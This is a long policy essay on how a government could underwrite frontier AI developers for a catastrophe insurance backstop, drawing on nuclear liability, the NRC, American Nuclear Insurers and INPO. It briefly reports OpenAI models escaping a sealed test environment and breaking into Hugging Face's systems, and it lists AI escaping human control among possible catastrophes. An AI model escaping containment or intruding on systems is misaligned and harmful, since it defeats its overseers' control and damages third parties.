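# Who would judge the risk of frontier AI developers for a government insurance backstop

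## What a government would need to know before insuring an AI developer

A government insurance backstop is a state's promise to pay losses above the amount that private insurers and the affected industry will cover. The United States has one for nuclear accidents and another for terrorist attacks. Over the past few years, lawyers, policy researchers and insurers have proposed something similar for frontier AI developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The proposals have broadly similar funding sources but much less detail on who would judge how dangerous each developer is and what it should pay for the backstop.

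The losses at issue vary enormously. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped a sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen judges that none of that summer's breakouts did substantial real-world harm. Among the most severe possibilities, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues list AI-enabled bioterrorism, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). No one has cost figures for events like these. To indicate the scale, they put the direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States above $10 trillion.

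### Premiums, layers and the state's promise

An insurer takes a fixed payment, called a premium, and in exchange agrees to cover a possible loss up to a stated limit. The business works because the insurer has many customers whose losses are mostly unrelated. A fire in one warehouse, for example, has little effect on the chance of a fire in another. Insurers also buy insurance, from companies called reinsurers, so that one terrible year does not bankrupt them.

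For large risks, several payers usually divide the loss into bands, or layers. A layer starts at one amount, *a*, and stops at another, *b*. Its payer owes whatever part of a loss *L* falls between them:

payment = min(max(*L* − *a*, 0), *b* − *a*)

Suppose private insurers pay the first $500 million of losses from an AI accident, the developers jointly pay losses between $500 million and $20 billion, and the government pays anything above $20 billion. A $30 billion accident would then cost the insurers $500 million, the developers $19.5 billion and the government $10 billion, while a $2 billion accident would cost the government nothing.

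The top layer has an expected cost even though it pays nothing in most years. Insurers call the expected yearly loss on a cover its pure premium. For a single kind of accident, that is the yearly chance of the accident times what the layer would pay. If the $30 billion accident has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, the pure premium for the government's layer is $10 million. At one in a hundred, it is $100 million. These odds are invented, but the tenfold gap between them fairly reflects how uncertain a real estimate would be.

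A private insurer would want far more than the expected loss for a layer like this, because it has to keep enough capital to pay the claim. A government can borrow more cheaply and reliably. *A Federal Reinsurer Could Help*, a comment by the environmental group NRDC on a plan for a federal reinsurer of natural disasters, gives this as the reason such a body could sell steadier and less expensive cover. Under the plan, prices would still reflect the risk.

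A government could also offer a backstop without pricing the risk in advance. Under the US terrorism insurance program, as AI Frontiers describes it, insurers pay a deductible, the government pays most of the remaining losses in an extreme event, and the Treasury can recover money later through surcharges on commercial premiums. Nobody has to estimate the chance of an attack. A similar program for AI would charge careful and reckless developers the same. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has produced moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A backstop meant to make developers safer needs someone to distinguish the careful ones from the reckless ones.

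### Four tasks

Underwriting means deciding whether to cover a risk, on what conditions and at what price. For a frontier AI backstop, this involves four tasks that require different skills, and one institution need not do them all.

Admitting a developer means setting minimum conditions for cover and refusing companies that fail to meet them. In an ordinary market, a refused company can try another insurer. If the law makes cover compulsory, a refusal amounts to an order to stop work, so whoever decides on admission is in effect licensing developers, even if the statute doesn't call it that.

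To price insurance, a government would need to measure how much riskier one developer is than another. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' frontier models. The models were of similar age and ability, but the results varied dramatically, apparently because the companies' safeguards differed. A flat price would ignore such differences and invite adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy and the safer ones stay away.

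Monitoring means reassessing a developer's risk throughout the life of the policy, because the developer may release a new model, drop a safeguard or start selling to hospitals a month after signing.

Finally, the government would need to estimate the losses that could hit many policyholders at once, a risk insurers call accumulation. Three providers account for over 80% of foundation-model deployments, according to figures Trout and colleagues use, so a defect in one model could produce claims from thousands of otherwise unrelated businesses. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, worries that one provider's mistake could cause 1,000 or 10,000 losses. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways AI losses could accumulate across separate lines of insurance. Private insurers can exclude such losses from their policies, but a government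 providing a backstop can't, because those are the losses it has promised to pay.

### Why so few people can make the judgment

Insurers base most prices on past claims, but the record for AI is short and uneven. Allen groups together cases in which a system confidently generated false content or something close to it: 812 Canadian dollars for a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot made up, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake of its executives, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. The grouping is loose, since a copyright settlement is not really about false content, but the amounts do span six orders of magnitude. There is no record of larger losses.

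Waiting for a track record would not help a government much. If five developers operated for ten years without a catastrophe, the record would cover fifty developer-years. The probability of such a record is about 95% if the true chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand per developer per year, and still about 60% if it is one in a hundred. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore give a government little basis for choosing between the two estimates, even though they imply prices that differ tenfold. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that the risk stays constant as the models change.

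The risk a government would insure doesn't stay constant. According to the estimates Trout and colleagues rely on, the length of task that AI agents can complete unaided is doubling roughly every four months. If that continues, the models covered at the end of a one-year policy will handle tasks eight times as long as those covered at its start. Trout and colleagues also report an index that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) built from public data. It shows incidents per unit of AI use falling by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though they warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. Even if the index is accurate, incidents have become more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025. An actuary who extrapolated from the falling incident rate alone would set the price of the top layer of coverage too low.

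The usual answer is to model the causes of accidents. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that insurers of such rare events would have to work out, step by step, how an accident could happen, as insurers do when they price the risk of nuclear reactors. Staff of AIUC make the same point in Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, arguing that clearer liability law leaves less room for legal manoeuvre but someone must still model the technology. Trout and colleagues would have underwriters use technical test results as a partial substitute for missing claims data. This seems right as far as it goes, but it shifts the difficulty from the actuary to the tester, who needs access to the model and enough skill to recognise a bad result.

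Both are scarce outside the developers. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, underwriters lost the chance to examine it. Allen reports that an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk." Public agencies are in a similar position. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the rationale for one prominent policy idea is that agencies understand frontier systems less well than the laboratories that build them. The people best able to assess a developer tend to work for it or for a competitor.

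### What a developer can buy in late 2026

Specialist AI policies top out at roughly $50 million. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to that amount, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. CSIS gives the same limit for AIUC and $25 million for Armilla AI, another specialist. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and virtually none for larger ones.

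Frontier developers today are much closer to the first number. In October 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the policy, reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. That figure is a year old, but nobody has published a higher one. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times as large, and the company is paying it from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly looked into captives, subsidiaries that a firm sets up to insure itself, but these add no money from outside the firm.

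The registration statement for Anthropic's planned share offering, quoted by the National Law Review, warns that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have "sufficient capacity or expertise to underwrite insurance commensurate with such exposure." The warning is weak evidence about the size of the risk, because lawyers write these statements defensively and gain by listing every danger. It is still a striking admission from a company that would be among the first customers. A larger public budget could add capacity, which in the insurance trade means money available to pay claims, but it would not supply the missing expertise.

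George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it does not exist. Nick Studer of the broker Marsh also sees too little capacity but thinks that is changing. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whose argument Allen takes up, expect worries about AI insurability to prove exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market should grow as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about a chatbot's bad advice, but their argument is weaker for the top layers of cover, where there are no claims from which a market could learn.

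According to the Journal report, insurers often underwrite AI policies by simulating how the system behaves, so even a small policy shows that an outside party has examined the technology and is willing to risk money on it. For a company with tens of billions in the bank, that examination could be worth more than the coverage.

A liability insurer's payouts would depend on what courts hold AI developers responsible for, which is unsettled. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts are unsure how liability for harm from a rogue model would be divided between the company that built it and the customer that deployed it. An underwriter setting a developer's premium would therefore have to estimate how courts will rule as well as how the model will behave.

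### The proposals, and who would do the underwriting

Most published designs borrow from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the US law on nuclear liability. Private insurers cover the first losses from a reactor accident, reactor operators jointly cover the next layer, and the government is the backstop for losses beyond that.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025), an April 2025 working paper, proposes three tiers for frontier AI: compulsory private liability insurance, an industry-run risk pool, and federal reinsurance for extreme events. The pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, whereas the nuclear industry's layer exists for disasters. This would leave unsettled who would cover the wide range of losses between the pool and the state. On underwriting, the abstract proposes "adaptive eligibility criteria" and placement within an existing federal agency, but it doesn't name the agency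 or identify who would write and apply the criteria.

*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) also starts from Price-Anderson and adds a pricing model and a plan for oversight. Its leading examples are risk tools in health care and autonomous vehicles, where accidents happen often enough to be counted. Its abstract, too, identifies no assessor.

Allen wants Congress to prepare a backstop now and phase it in after a national database of AI incidents has begun to supply loss data. Without such data, he warns, a backstop would be "authorized in the dark." He also asks for a statutory definition of the triggering event and an authority to certify that it has happened, as the Treasury secretary does for terrorism. As a warning, he cites the pharmaceutical company Merck, which fought its insurers for years over whether a 2017 cyberattack counted as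 war, with about $1.4 billion at stake. To judge risk before any such event, he proposes that licensed private bodies verify developers' systems, but he leaves open who would turn their findings into a price for the government's layer of coverage. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea of those bodies, sponsored his paper.

He also writes that if the optimists about insurability are right, the backstop would never trigger and so would cost nothing. The government would pay no claims in that case, but the developer would still gain from holding the promise, and an insurer would charge for it from the first day.

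The July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues draws on the most expertise, but its contributors also have the most at stake. Its 37 authors include staff of AIUC, Aon and the insurers QBE and Generali, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, though being listed did not require agreeing with every claim. The report outlines three layers of cover. Conventional insurers would pay first, then a mutual owned by the developers it insures, then the government. Private insurers would help with pricing, distribution and claims. In return for its backing, the government could require security measures, transparency and premium contributions. It could also give underwriters summary scores that no private evaluator could produce, drawn from classified tests of, for example, how useful a model is for building biological weapons.

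That last suggestion is the most specific that any of the four designs gets about where technical judgment would come from. The report leaves the division of responsibilities between the public and private sectors to a future paper. According to CSIS, the report proposes an AI scheme with roughly $500 million in private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But in the report, $500 million and about $13 billion are the figures for the nuclear scheme, and the report labels the proportions in its AI diagram as illustrative.

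Cristian Trout, the lead author, went further in an earlier solo paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), which proposes that the government insure developers directly and charge each a compulsory fee that reflects its risk.

### What governments have done

As of late October 2026, no government appears to have enacted or formally proposed a backstop for frontier AI developers. Congress has yet to pass any federal AI law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and is out of session until after the November elections. The current bills concern testing and control. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors. Anthropic's own draft would let the government ask a judge to halt a model that poses an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or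 serious injuries. Think tanks such as FDD (2026) are still asking the Treasury to create a federal reinsurance program even for ordinary cyberattacks, where insurers have decades of claims.

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law, a position that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supports. If courts go along, developers will need more insurance than the market can yet provide. Some Democrats oppose federal rescues. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* describes a draft House resolution, not yet introduced, against rescuing firms that fail because of an AI crash. The resolution addresses financial collapse, and refusing help would be harder after an accident with thousands of victims. Trout and colleagues doubt that any government can credibly commit in advance to refusing help. On their view, the state is already the insurer of last resort but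 collects no premium and sets no conditions.

China has come closest to a formal scheme. In March 2026, four of its agencies issued guidelines on insurance for science and technology that call for a national system of risk reserves. The guidelines include AI among the priority sectors and make three regions pilot zones. Allen says the purpose is to speed up the adoption of new technology. He does not mention a layer reserved for catastrophes or a body that would rate the developers of the most capable models.

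### Three tests

Any institution that might take on some of the four tasks faces the same three tests.

Technical capacity is the staff, skills, tools and access needed to assess a developer. Even an excellent team will do little better than a careful journalist if it sees only published material. An institution can have the capacity for one task but not another. For example, checking a security control at a single company takes different knowledge from estimating how one flaw would spread through thousands of its customers.

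An assessor has a conflict of interest when it has a stake in a particular answer. The obvious case is an assessor paid by the company it assesses. Anthropic's draft bill would allow developers to pay their evaluators so long as the fee does not depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to favor the developer, but evaluators would still want to be hired again. Insurers present themselves as the solution because they lose their own money if they misjudge a risk, but this is true only of the losses they cover. An insurer that covers the first $500 million has little financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $5 billion or $500 billion, though the government most needs someone to estimate that difference.

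Regulatory capture is slower and doesn't require any single bad decision. A public body comes to serve the industry it oversees because of lobbying, staff who expect to work in the industry next, or dependence on the companies for information. Frontier AI seems vulnerable to capture because it has few developers, and they are rich and know more than their overseers. An agency that angered two or three of them could lose its information about most of the industry.

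## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the insurers who price reactor risk

Most AI backstop proposals borrow from nuclear power, where two bodies divide the work of judging risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses and inspects American reactors. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of just over twenty private insurance companies, sets the price of liability cover for each reactor site. Neither sets a price for losses above that cover, which are the losses an AI backstop would be meant to pay.

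### What the Price-Anderson Act fixes

The federal government had a monopoly on nuclear material until 1954. Private companies were slow to enter the field even after Congress opened it, because nobody could say what they might owe after an accident, according to *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), a study for a group of contractors that benefit from the law. The 1957 Act was meant to guarantee money for victims and cap what the industry could owe. Insurers formed a pool and offered $60 million of cover, and the government promised to indemnify operators above that amount. Until then no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million of cover, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report that the NRC commissioned for Congress.

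That federal promise has since lapsed for large reactors. In 1975 Congress created the retrospective premium, which every reactor owner owes only after one of them has an accident. According to the timeline in American Nuclear Insurers' *About Us*, private cover and these premiums together overtook the federal indemnity between the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and the Act's renewal in 1988. The law still caps liability for large reactors, and above the cap it commits Congress only to decide whether victims need more help. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that critics of the Act object to the cap, which is a subsidy even though the Treasury pays nothing for it in an ordinary year.

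The Act also makes reactor risk easier to underwrite, which AI proposals seldom mention. A reactor's liability policy covers anyone who contributed to the accident, apart from the US government. After a severe accident, the insurers and the insured give up most of their legal defenses, so victims need to show only that the release of nuclear material harmed them. ANI therefore doesn't have to guess how a court would divide the blame among the operator, the builder and a valve supplier, whereas an AI developer's underwriter would have to make that kind of guess.

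### The arithmetic for a large reactor

The Act requires the owner of a large reactor to buy as much liability cover as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. The American Nuclear Society says this amount has been $500 million since January 1, 2024. The Commission formally sets it in 10 CFR Part 140, its rules on financial protection, but in practice the insurers decide it. In June 2016 ANI told the Commission that it would raise its limit, and the Commission then raised the amount in the rule to $450 million, according to the notice reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *NRC issues final rule to increase maximum amount of primary nuclear liability*.

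The next layer consists of retrospective premiums. The rules now in force, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* (2026), limit them to $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident and to $24,714,000 in any one calendar year. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counts 95 reactors in the scheme: 94 operating units and a closed one at San Onofre in California. Together they could owe

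95 × $158,026,000 ≈ $15.0 billion.

If a court finds that claims may exceed the money available, each reactor owes up to 5% more, which adds about $750 million. With the $500 million of private cover, the total comes to roughly $16.3 billion. Three invented accidents show who would pay:

| Loss | ANI's insurers | Reactor owners together | Share per reactor | Left to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
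| $300 million | $300 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion | $47 million | 0 |
| $30 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion | $166 million | $13.7 billion |

Because of the yearly limit, the money would arrive slowly. All the owners together would pay no more than about $2.3 billion in any one year, and after the largest accident they would still be paying in the seventh year.

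Owners owe the same share for every reactor, including the one that had the accident, however well each is run. This gives them a strong reason to watch one another and helps explain why they set up their own ratings body. Because the share doesn't vary with risk, a retrospective premium needs no underwriter, but it does need many members. At the nuclear rate, five AI developers would raise $790 million in total. To fill the industry layer used as an example earlier, from $500 million to $20 billion, each would have to owe $3.9 billion and convince someone every year that it could pay.

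### The formula for smaller reactors

For most reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts of electricity, Part 140 sets the amount of cover by multiplication:

cover = $185 × thermal power in kilowatts × population factor

The operator finds the population factor by drawing a circle around the reactor with a radius in miles equal to the square root of the reactor's thermal power in megawatts. It divides the population of each town or district in the circle by the square of its distance from the reactor and adds up the results. The factor is 1 for a sum of 1,000 or less and rises in steps of 0.2 to 2 for a sum above 9,000.

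For example, a reactor of 250 thermal megawatts, about the size of one module in some of the new small designs, has a circle with a radius of 15.8 miles. If the circle contains a village of 5,000 people two miles away, a town of 40,000 at five miles and a city of 100,000 at ten, these contribute 1,250, 1,600 and 1,000. The total of 3,850 gives a factor of 1.4. The base amount is $46.25 million, so the operator must hold $64.75 million, which the rule rounds up to $64.8 million. If no one lived in the circle, the operator would need $46.3 million.

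The formula is outdated. The rule still specifies the 1950 census as its starting point, although it allows later data, and it caps the result at $74 million, the largest policy ANI sold in 1966. A reactor just below the 100-megawatt line needs at most $74 million of cover, while one just above it needs $500 million and must join the retrospective scheme. Any AI rule based on a size threshold, such as the computing power used to train a model, would create a similar jump in requirements.

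Small reactors still have a federal indemnity of up to about $500 million above their own cover. The government charges a fee for it, which is the closest it has come to pricing its own layer of reactor liability. The Act sets the fee at $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity, so the example reactor would pay $7,500. If that were a pure premium, it would imply odds of about one in 66,000 a year that the whole indemnity would be used up, but nobody derived the fee from such odds. The fee depends on the reactor's size, not the operator's record.

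### What the Commission checks under Part 140

The rest of Part 140 is mostly about whether someone can pay. An operator proves that it is insured by sending the Commission a copy of the policy, or its declarations page, with a certificate from the insurers. It may instead show that its own resources are adequate, with three years of financial statements and an accountant's opinion. Each year it must also prove that it could pay its retrospective premium, with a surety bond, a letter of credit, government securities in escrow or evidence of enough cash flow within three months. If its protection is inadequate, the Commission can suspend or revoke its license.

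Each operator of a large reactor also signs an indemnity agreement, a slightly misleading name now that the federal layer has gone. Under the agreement, the government pays any retrospective premium that the operator fails to pay, then takes a lien on the operator's property to recover the money. The taxpayer is therefore guaranteeing the operators' credit, a risk that an official can judge from a balance sheet.

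These provisions don't require anyone to judge how likely a particular large reactor is to have an accident. The Commission publishes a model policy in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Energy Liability Policy* (2022), but disclaims any endorsement of provisions that concern only the business relationship between insurer and insured. Connecticut's insurance department examines ANI's finances.

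### How American Nuclear Insurers sets a price

ANI has very few accidents to learn from. Insurers paid about $71 million over Three Mile Island, including the cost of litigation that lasted until 2003, and no American reactor accident has come near the limit of its cover. Arceneaux and colleagues say that "underwriting judgment represents the predominant factor in the rating process." Much of their chapter on insurance came from ANI, so the regulator passed the insurer's description of its own method on to Congress. ANI's candor makes the description more believable, but Congress got no outside assessment of whether the prices are right.

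Underwriters start from the reactor's type, use, size, location and containment, the structure built to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Size and location matter most. Premiums are higher for bigger reactors and for those near many people or expensive property, and underwriters also consider earthquakes and weather. They then compare the reactor's operating history with that of all the others they insure and add a credit or a charge. That history includes radioactive releases, abnormal events and regulatory performance, so the Commission's work affects the price. A second or third reactor on the same site gets a large discount because the units share one policy limit.

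As well as relying on the Commission, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) sends its own engineers to inspect the plants, partly to collect information for rating. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* describes these inspections as independent of those by the Commission and the operators' own inspection body, though the three stay in contact to avoid repeating work. The engineers also recommend ways to make a loss less likely or less severe. ANI's paper *Nuclear insurance risk assessment using risk-based methodology* calls the process "primarily qualitative." Some of the staff have long experience, including Seth Breitmaier, the director of specialty risk engineering, who has been at ANI for fifteen years and appears in WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026).

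In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million. Using the Commission's risk estimates, Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of core damage, meaning serious overheating of the fuel, at about 0.5% a year for the whole country, or roughly one in 19,000 per reactor. Even if every such accident used up the full $500 million, the pure premium, which covers only expected losses, would be about $27,000. ANI charges about forty times as much. It can later refund up to 75% of premiums, depending on the whole industry's losses, but even the maximum refund would leave the price at about ten times the pure premium.

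Some of the gap has ordinary explanations. The premium has to pay for inspectors, lawyers and the capital behind the policy, which also covers small releases and terrorism. Insurers may also distrust the estimate, with reason. But American Nuclear Insurers (2021) wrote in a letter that it was believed to be the only source of third-party nuclear liability insurance in the country. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the margin is prudence and how much comes from being the only seller.

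Premiums change little after accidents. They rose modestly after Three Mile Island, and ANI increased the amount of cover it sold. After Fukushima in 2011, one member company left the pool, but premiums did not change. Customers benefit from this steadiness, which is arguably the purpose of a pool. It also suggests that premiums give an operator little information about how dangerous its plant has become.

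ANI is much less comfortable with risks that could produce many claims at once. It can cover terrorism at every site because the federal terrorism program reinsures it. Without that program, it would probably replace the separate limits for each site with one limit shared by the whole industry. Apart from terrorism, nuclear accidents are local and separate, so ANI has had little practice in estimating how losses could add up across sites.

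### Is the regulator an underwriter?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission grades reactors more carefully than any insurer could afford to, and it uses the results to decide where to inspect and what to order fixed. It does not charge for the risk, though proposals that put a federal agency in charge of an AI backstop can give that impression.

The Commission's main tool is probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power. They trace what happens if each safety system then works or fails, and multiply the probabilities along every path that ends in a damaged core. The Commission wants the chance of core damage to stay below one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and its benchmark for a large early release of radioactivity is one in 100,000. The Commission keeps its own models, independent of the operators', and 68 of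 them cover all the operating reactors.

Two further programs estimate risk from what happens at the plants. When inspectors find a fault, staff estimate how much it raised the chance of an accident. When something goes wrong in operation, the Accident Sequence Precursor program calculates how much closer the plant came to core damage, so near misses provide data even when there are no disasters.

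Somebody could use this to price the top layer. Suppose a large early release had a one in 100,000 chance each year and would cost $30 billion. The pure premium for the $13.7 billion left to Congress would then be $137,000 per reactor per year. The probability is a target and the loss is hypothetical, but the Commission has plant-by-plant figures that could replace the target. Congress has never told anyone to calculate this premium and charge it.

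The models may be too unreliable for setting premiums. When the agency reviewed the risk from earthquakes, fires and storms, the estimates differed between plants by several orders of magnitude. For earthquakes, part of the difference came from the analysts' methods rather than the plants. An error of that size matters less when an inspector is choosing which pump to check than when it multiplies an operator's bill by a hundred. The inspection findings, by contrast, vary too little to help an underwriter much in separating good plants from bad ones. The Commission recorded 422 findings in 2019 and rated more than 99% as having very low significance, so at most four stood out across the entire fleet.

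Of the four tasks an AI backstop would require, the Commission admits reactors and monitors them. ANI also monitors them and prices the first $500 million of risk. Nobody prices the risk above the liability cap. ANI could in principle refuse to insure a plant, which would threaten its license unless the owner could prove that it had the resources itself. ANI does decline to insure existing Energy Department nuclear sites, where the government indemnifies contractors directly.

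### Money, staff and Davis-Besse

The Commission has far more technical capacity than any body that now oversees AI. Its budget is a little under $1 billion a year, and it has had slightly under 3,000 staff in recent years. Since the late 1970s it has stationed inspectors permanently at the plants, at least two to a site, and operators must answer its questions.

Most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget comes from fees on the companies it regulates. An operating reactor pays roughly $5 million a year, several times its insurance premium, plus hourly charges when the staff review an application. These fees create a weaker conflict of interest than an auditor has, because an operator can't take its business to another regulator. Still, the industry has reason to complain to Congress about the fees, and the commission would have fewer sources of revenue if the number of reactors fell.

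The best evidence about how the agency handles pressure from plant owners comes from Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In the fall of 2001 the staff worried that nozzles in the lids of reactors like this one might crack, and drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, its owner, objected, and the agency let it run until mid-February 2002. In March workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid, leaving only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold in the reactor's pressure at that spot.

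That December, the Commission's Inspector General concluded that the agency had waited in large part to limit the owner's costs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that inspections and performance ratings had given the Commission inaccurate and incomplete information about Davis-Besse, which it had considered a good performer, and that the process behind the delay lacked credibility.

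A mistake like this by the regulator can also mislead the insurer. ANI counts regulatory performance when it rates a reactor, so a good record with the Commission helps to earn a credit on the premium, and ANI can miss the same danger the Commission missed. A second set of inspectors helps only if they make their own checks. The case also illustrates the worry about regulatory capture. Officials weighed a definite cost to a company they dealt with every week against an uncertain danger, and gave the company several more weeks. As far as the inquiries showed, nobody took a bribe or planned to weaken the rules.

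White House pressure on the Commission is more recent. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their major rules for White House review. In May he signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the Commission at most eighteen months to decide on a new reactor and directed it to rewrite its regulations and reorganize its staff. In June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who as chairman in 2021 had approved the Price-Anderson report to Congress. When government funding lapsed that October, the Commission announced on its website that it had ceased normal operations but would continue critical health and safety work and "essential progress" on activities specified in Executive Order 14300.

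Congress had already moved in this direction with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the agency to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Faster decisions are a legitimate aim, and slow licensing has drawbacks. But Congress abolished the Commission's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the new orders partly restore that arrangement. An advantage of having ANI judge risk separately is that a president can't dismiss an insurance pool.

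### What an AI regulator would need

An AI regulator on the nuclear model would first need the power to license frontier AI developers, which no federal agency now has. Licensing was unusually easy to establish for nuclear power because the government owned the nuclear material and set conditions for private companies to enter the industry. AI developers already operate without a license and would have to accept one. Without licensing power, a regulator could still inspect companies that wanted the backstop, but it could not stop a company from operating without it.

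Resident inspectors would be the easiest part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's system to copy. Placing ten at each of five developers would take a staff of fifty. They would need a right of access to unreleased models, internal test results and security records, and the expertise to understand them. Secrecy would be a constant difficulty because safety reports describe both weaknesses and trade secrets.

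Frontier AI lacks stable designs, and this seems the most serious gap. Nearly all American power reactors belong to two families, and many have run for decades, so the Commission could refine one model of a plant over many years. Even so, in 2021 it recommended that Congress renew Price-Anderson for only ten years instead of the usual twenty, mainly because new reactor designs were coming, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) reports. Congress extended the Act by forty years, to the end of 2065. If new designs made the regulator want an early review of its own scheme, even a one-year term for AI cover seems long.

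An AI regulator would have to decide whether to license each model or the company that develops it. A reactor keeps its Price-Anderson protection for as long as it holds its license, so existing plants were unaffected when Congress let the authority to cover new plants lapse from the end of 2003 to August 2005. A developer that replaces its models every few months has no comparable long-lived asset to license. Licensing each model would require constant reviews, while licensing the company based on its procedures would give an underwriter less information about what the next model will do.

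The rating factors would also need replacing. Anyone can measure ANI's two most important ones, size and location. Training compute might stand in for size, although a smaller model with poor safeguards could be more dangerous. Location has no obvious equivalent. The number of hospitals, banks and power companies that depend on a model might serve instead, since they would be exposed to a failure, but a regulator would have to collect that information from customers as well as developers.

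Most importantly, there is no accepted model of how an AI catastrophe unfolds. OpenAI's breakout into Hugging Face this July was the kind of near miss that the Commission's precursor program scores for reactors. To score it, an analyst would need to know the sequence of further failures that could lead from a break-in at one company to a disaster, and the probability of each. There is no agreed list of those failures, let alone their probabilities.

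Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, would rely more on the insurer's side of the nuclear arrangement. He proposes a legal mandate that would lead to a single specialized insurer, preferably owned by the developers, covering only their catastrophic risks. He works for an AI insurer and offers no detailed comparison with direct licensing. ANI's record partly supports him, because it shows that a small specialist body can keep experienced engineers and stay in a market for decades. It doesn't show that such a body can price the largest losses, because ANI has never had to.

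The Commission's own tools for assessing risk took decades to develop. Insurers sold the first policy to a reactor operator in September 1958. The first probabilistic study of reactor accidents came in 1975, and the Commission did not request a systematic examination of every plant for its weaknesses until 1988, nine years after Three Mile Island. The review of earthquakes, fires and storms ended in 1999, and the present inspection program began in 2000. So for the first thirty years of Price-Anderson, the government charged operators by the kilowatt for its backing, without a risk estimate for each reactor.

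## Nuclear operators who rate and insure one another

In March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. That December, reactor owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects and rates its members' plants. They also own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to the plants and takes INPO's ratings into account. The two organizations are an obvious model for AI, where developers already employ most of the experts.

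"Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," the head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, explain that the public could abandon nuclear power after another accident because electricity has other sources. Banks don't face that threat, because most people think the economy needs them. The blogger Devanney puts more weight on money, arguing that Three Mile Island made owners realize, belatedly, that the Price-Anderson Act had turned them into one another's insurers. But the retrospective premium had made them liable for each other's accidents since 1975, and they had not set up joint inspections in the four years before Three Mile Island.

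### How the Institute rates a plant

An Institute team evaluates a plant's equipment, procedures and managers, and the knowledge and performance of its staff. Many of the inspectors have run plants themselves, which Devanney considers a great advantage over the Commission's staff. Some are on loan from members and later take what they have learned back to their own plants. By 2010 the Institute had completed more than 1,200 reviews, an average of more than 16 per plant.

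The team briefs the company's chief executive in person, in front of the plant's managers. Each plant gets a rating from one, the best, to five. Once a year the chief executives meet in a closed session, where the Institute's president shows the ratings on a screen, company by company. Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the Institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, quotes an executive who had attended. He said executives whose plants were rated one got praise and a plaque, while those with fours and fives had to listen to a frank discussion of their problems. He called the method "management by embarrassment" and attributed its success to pride, without mentioning insurance premiums.

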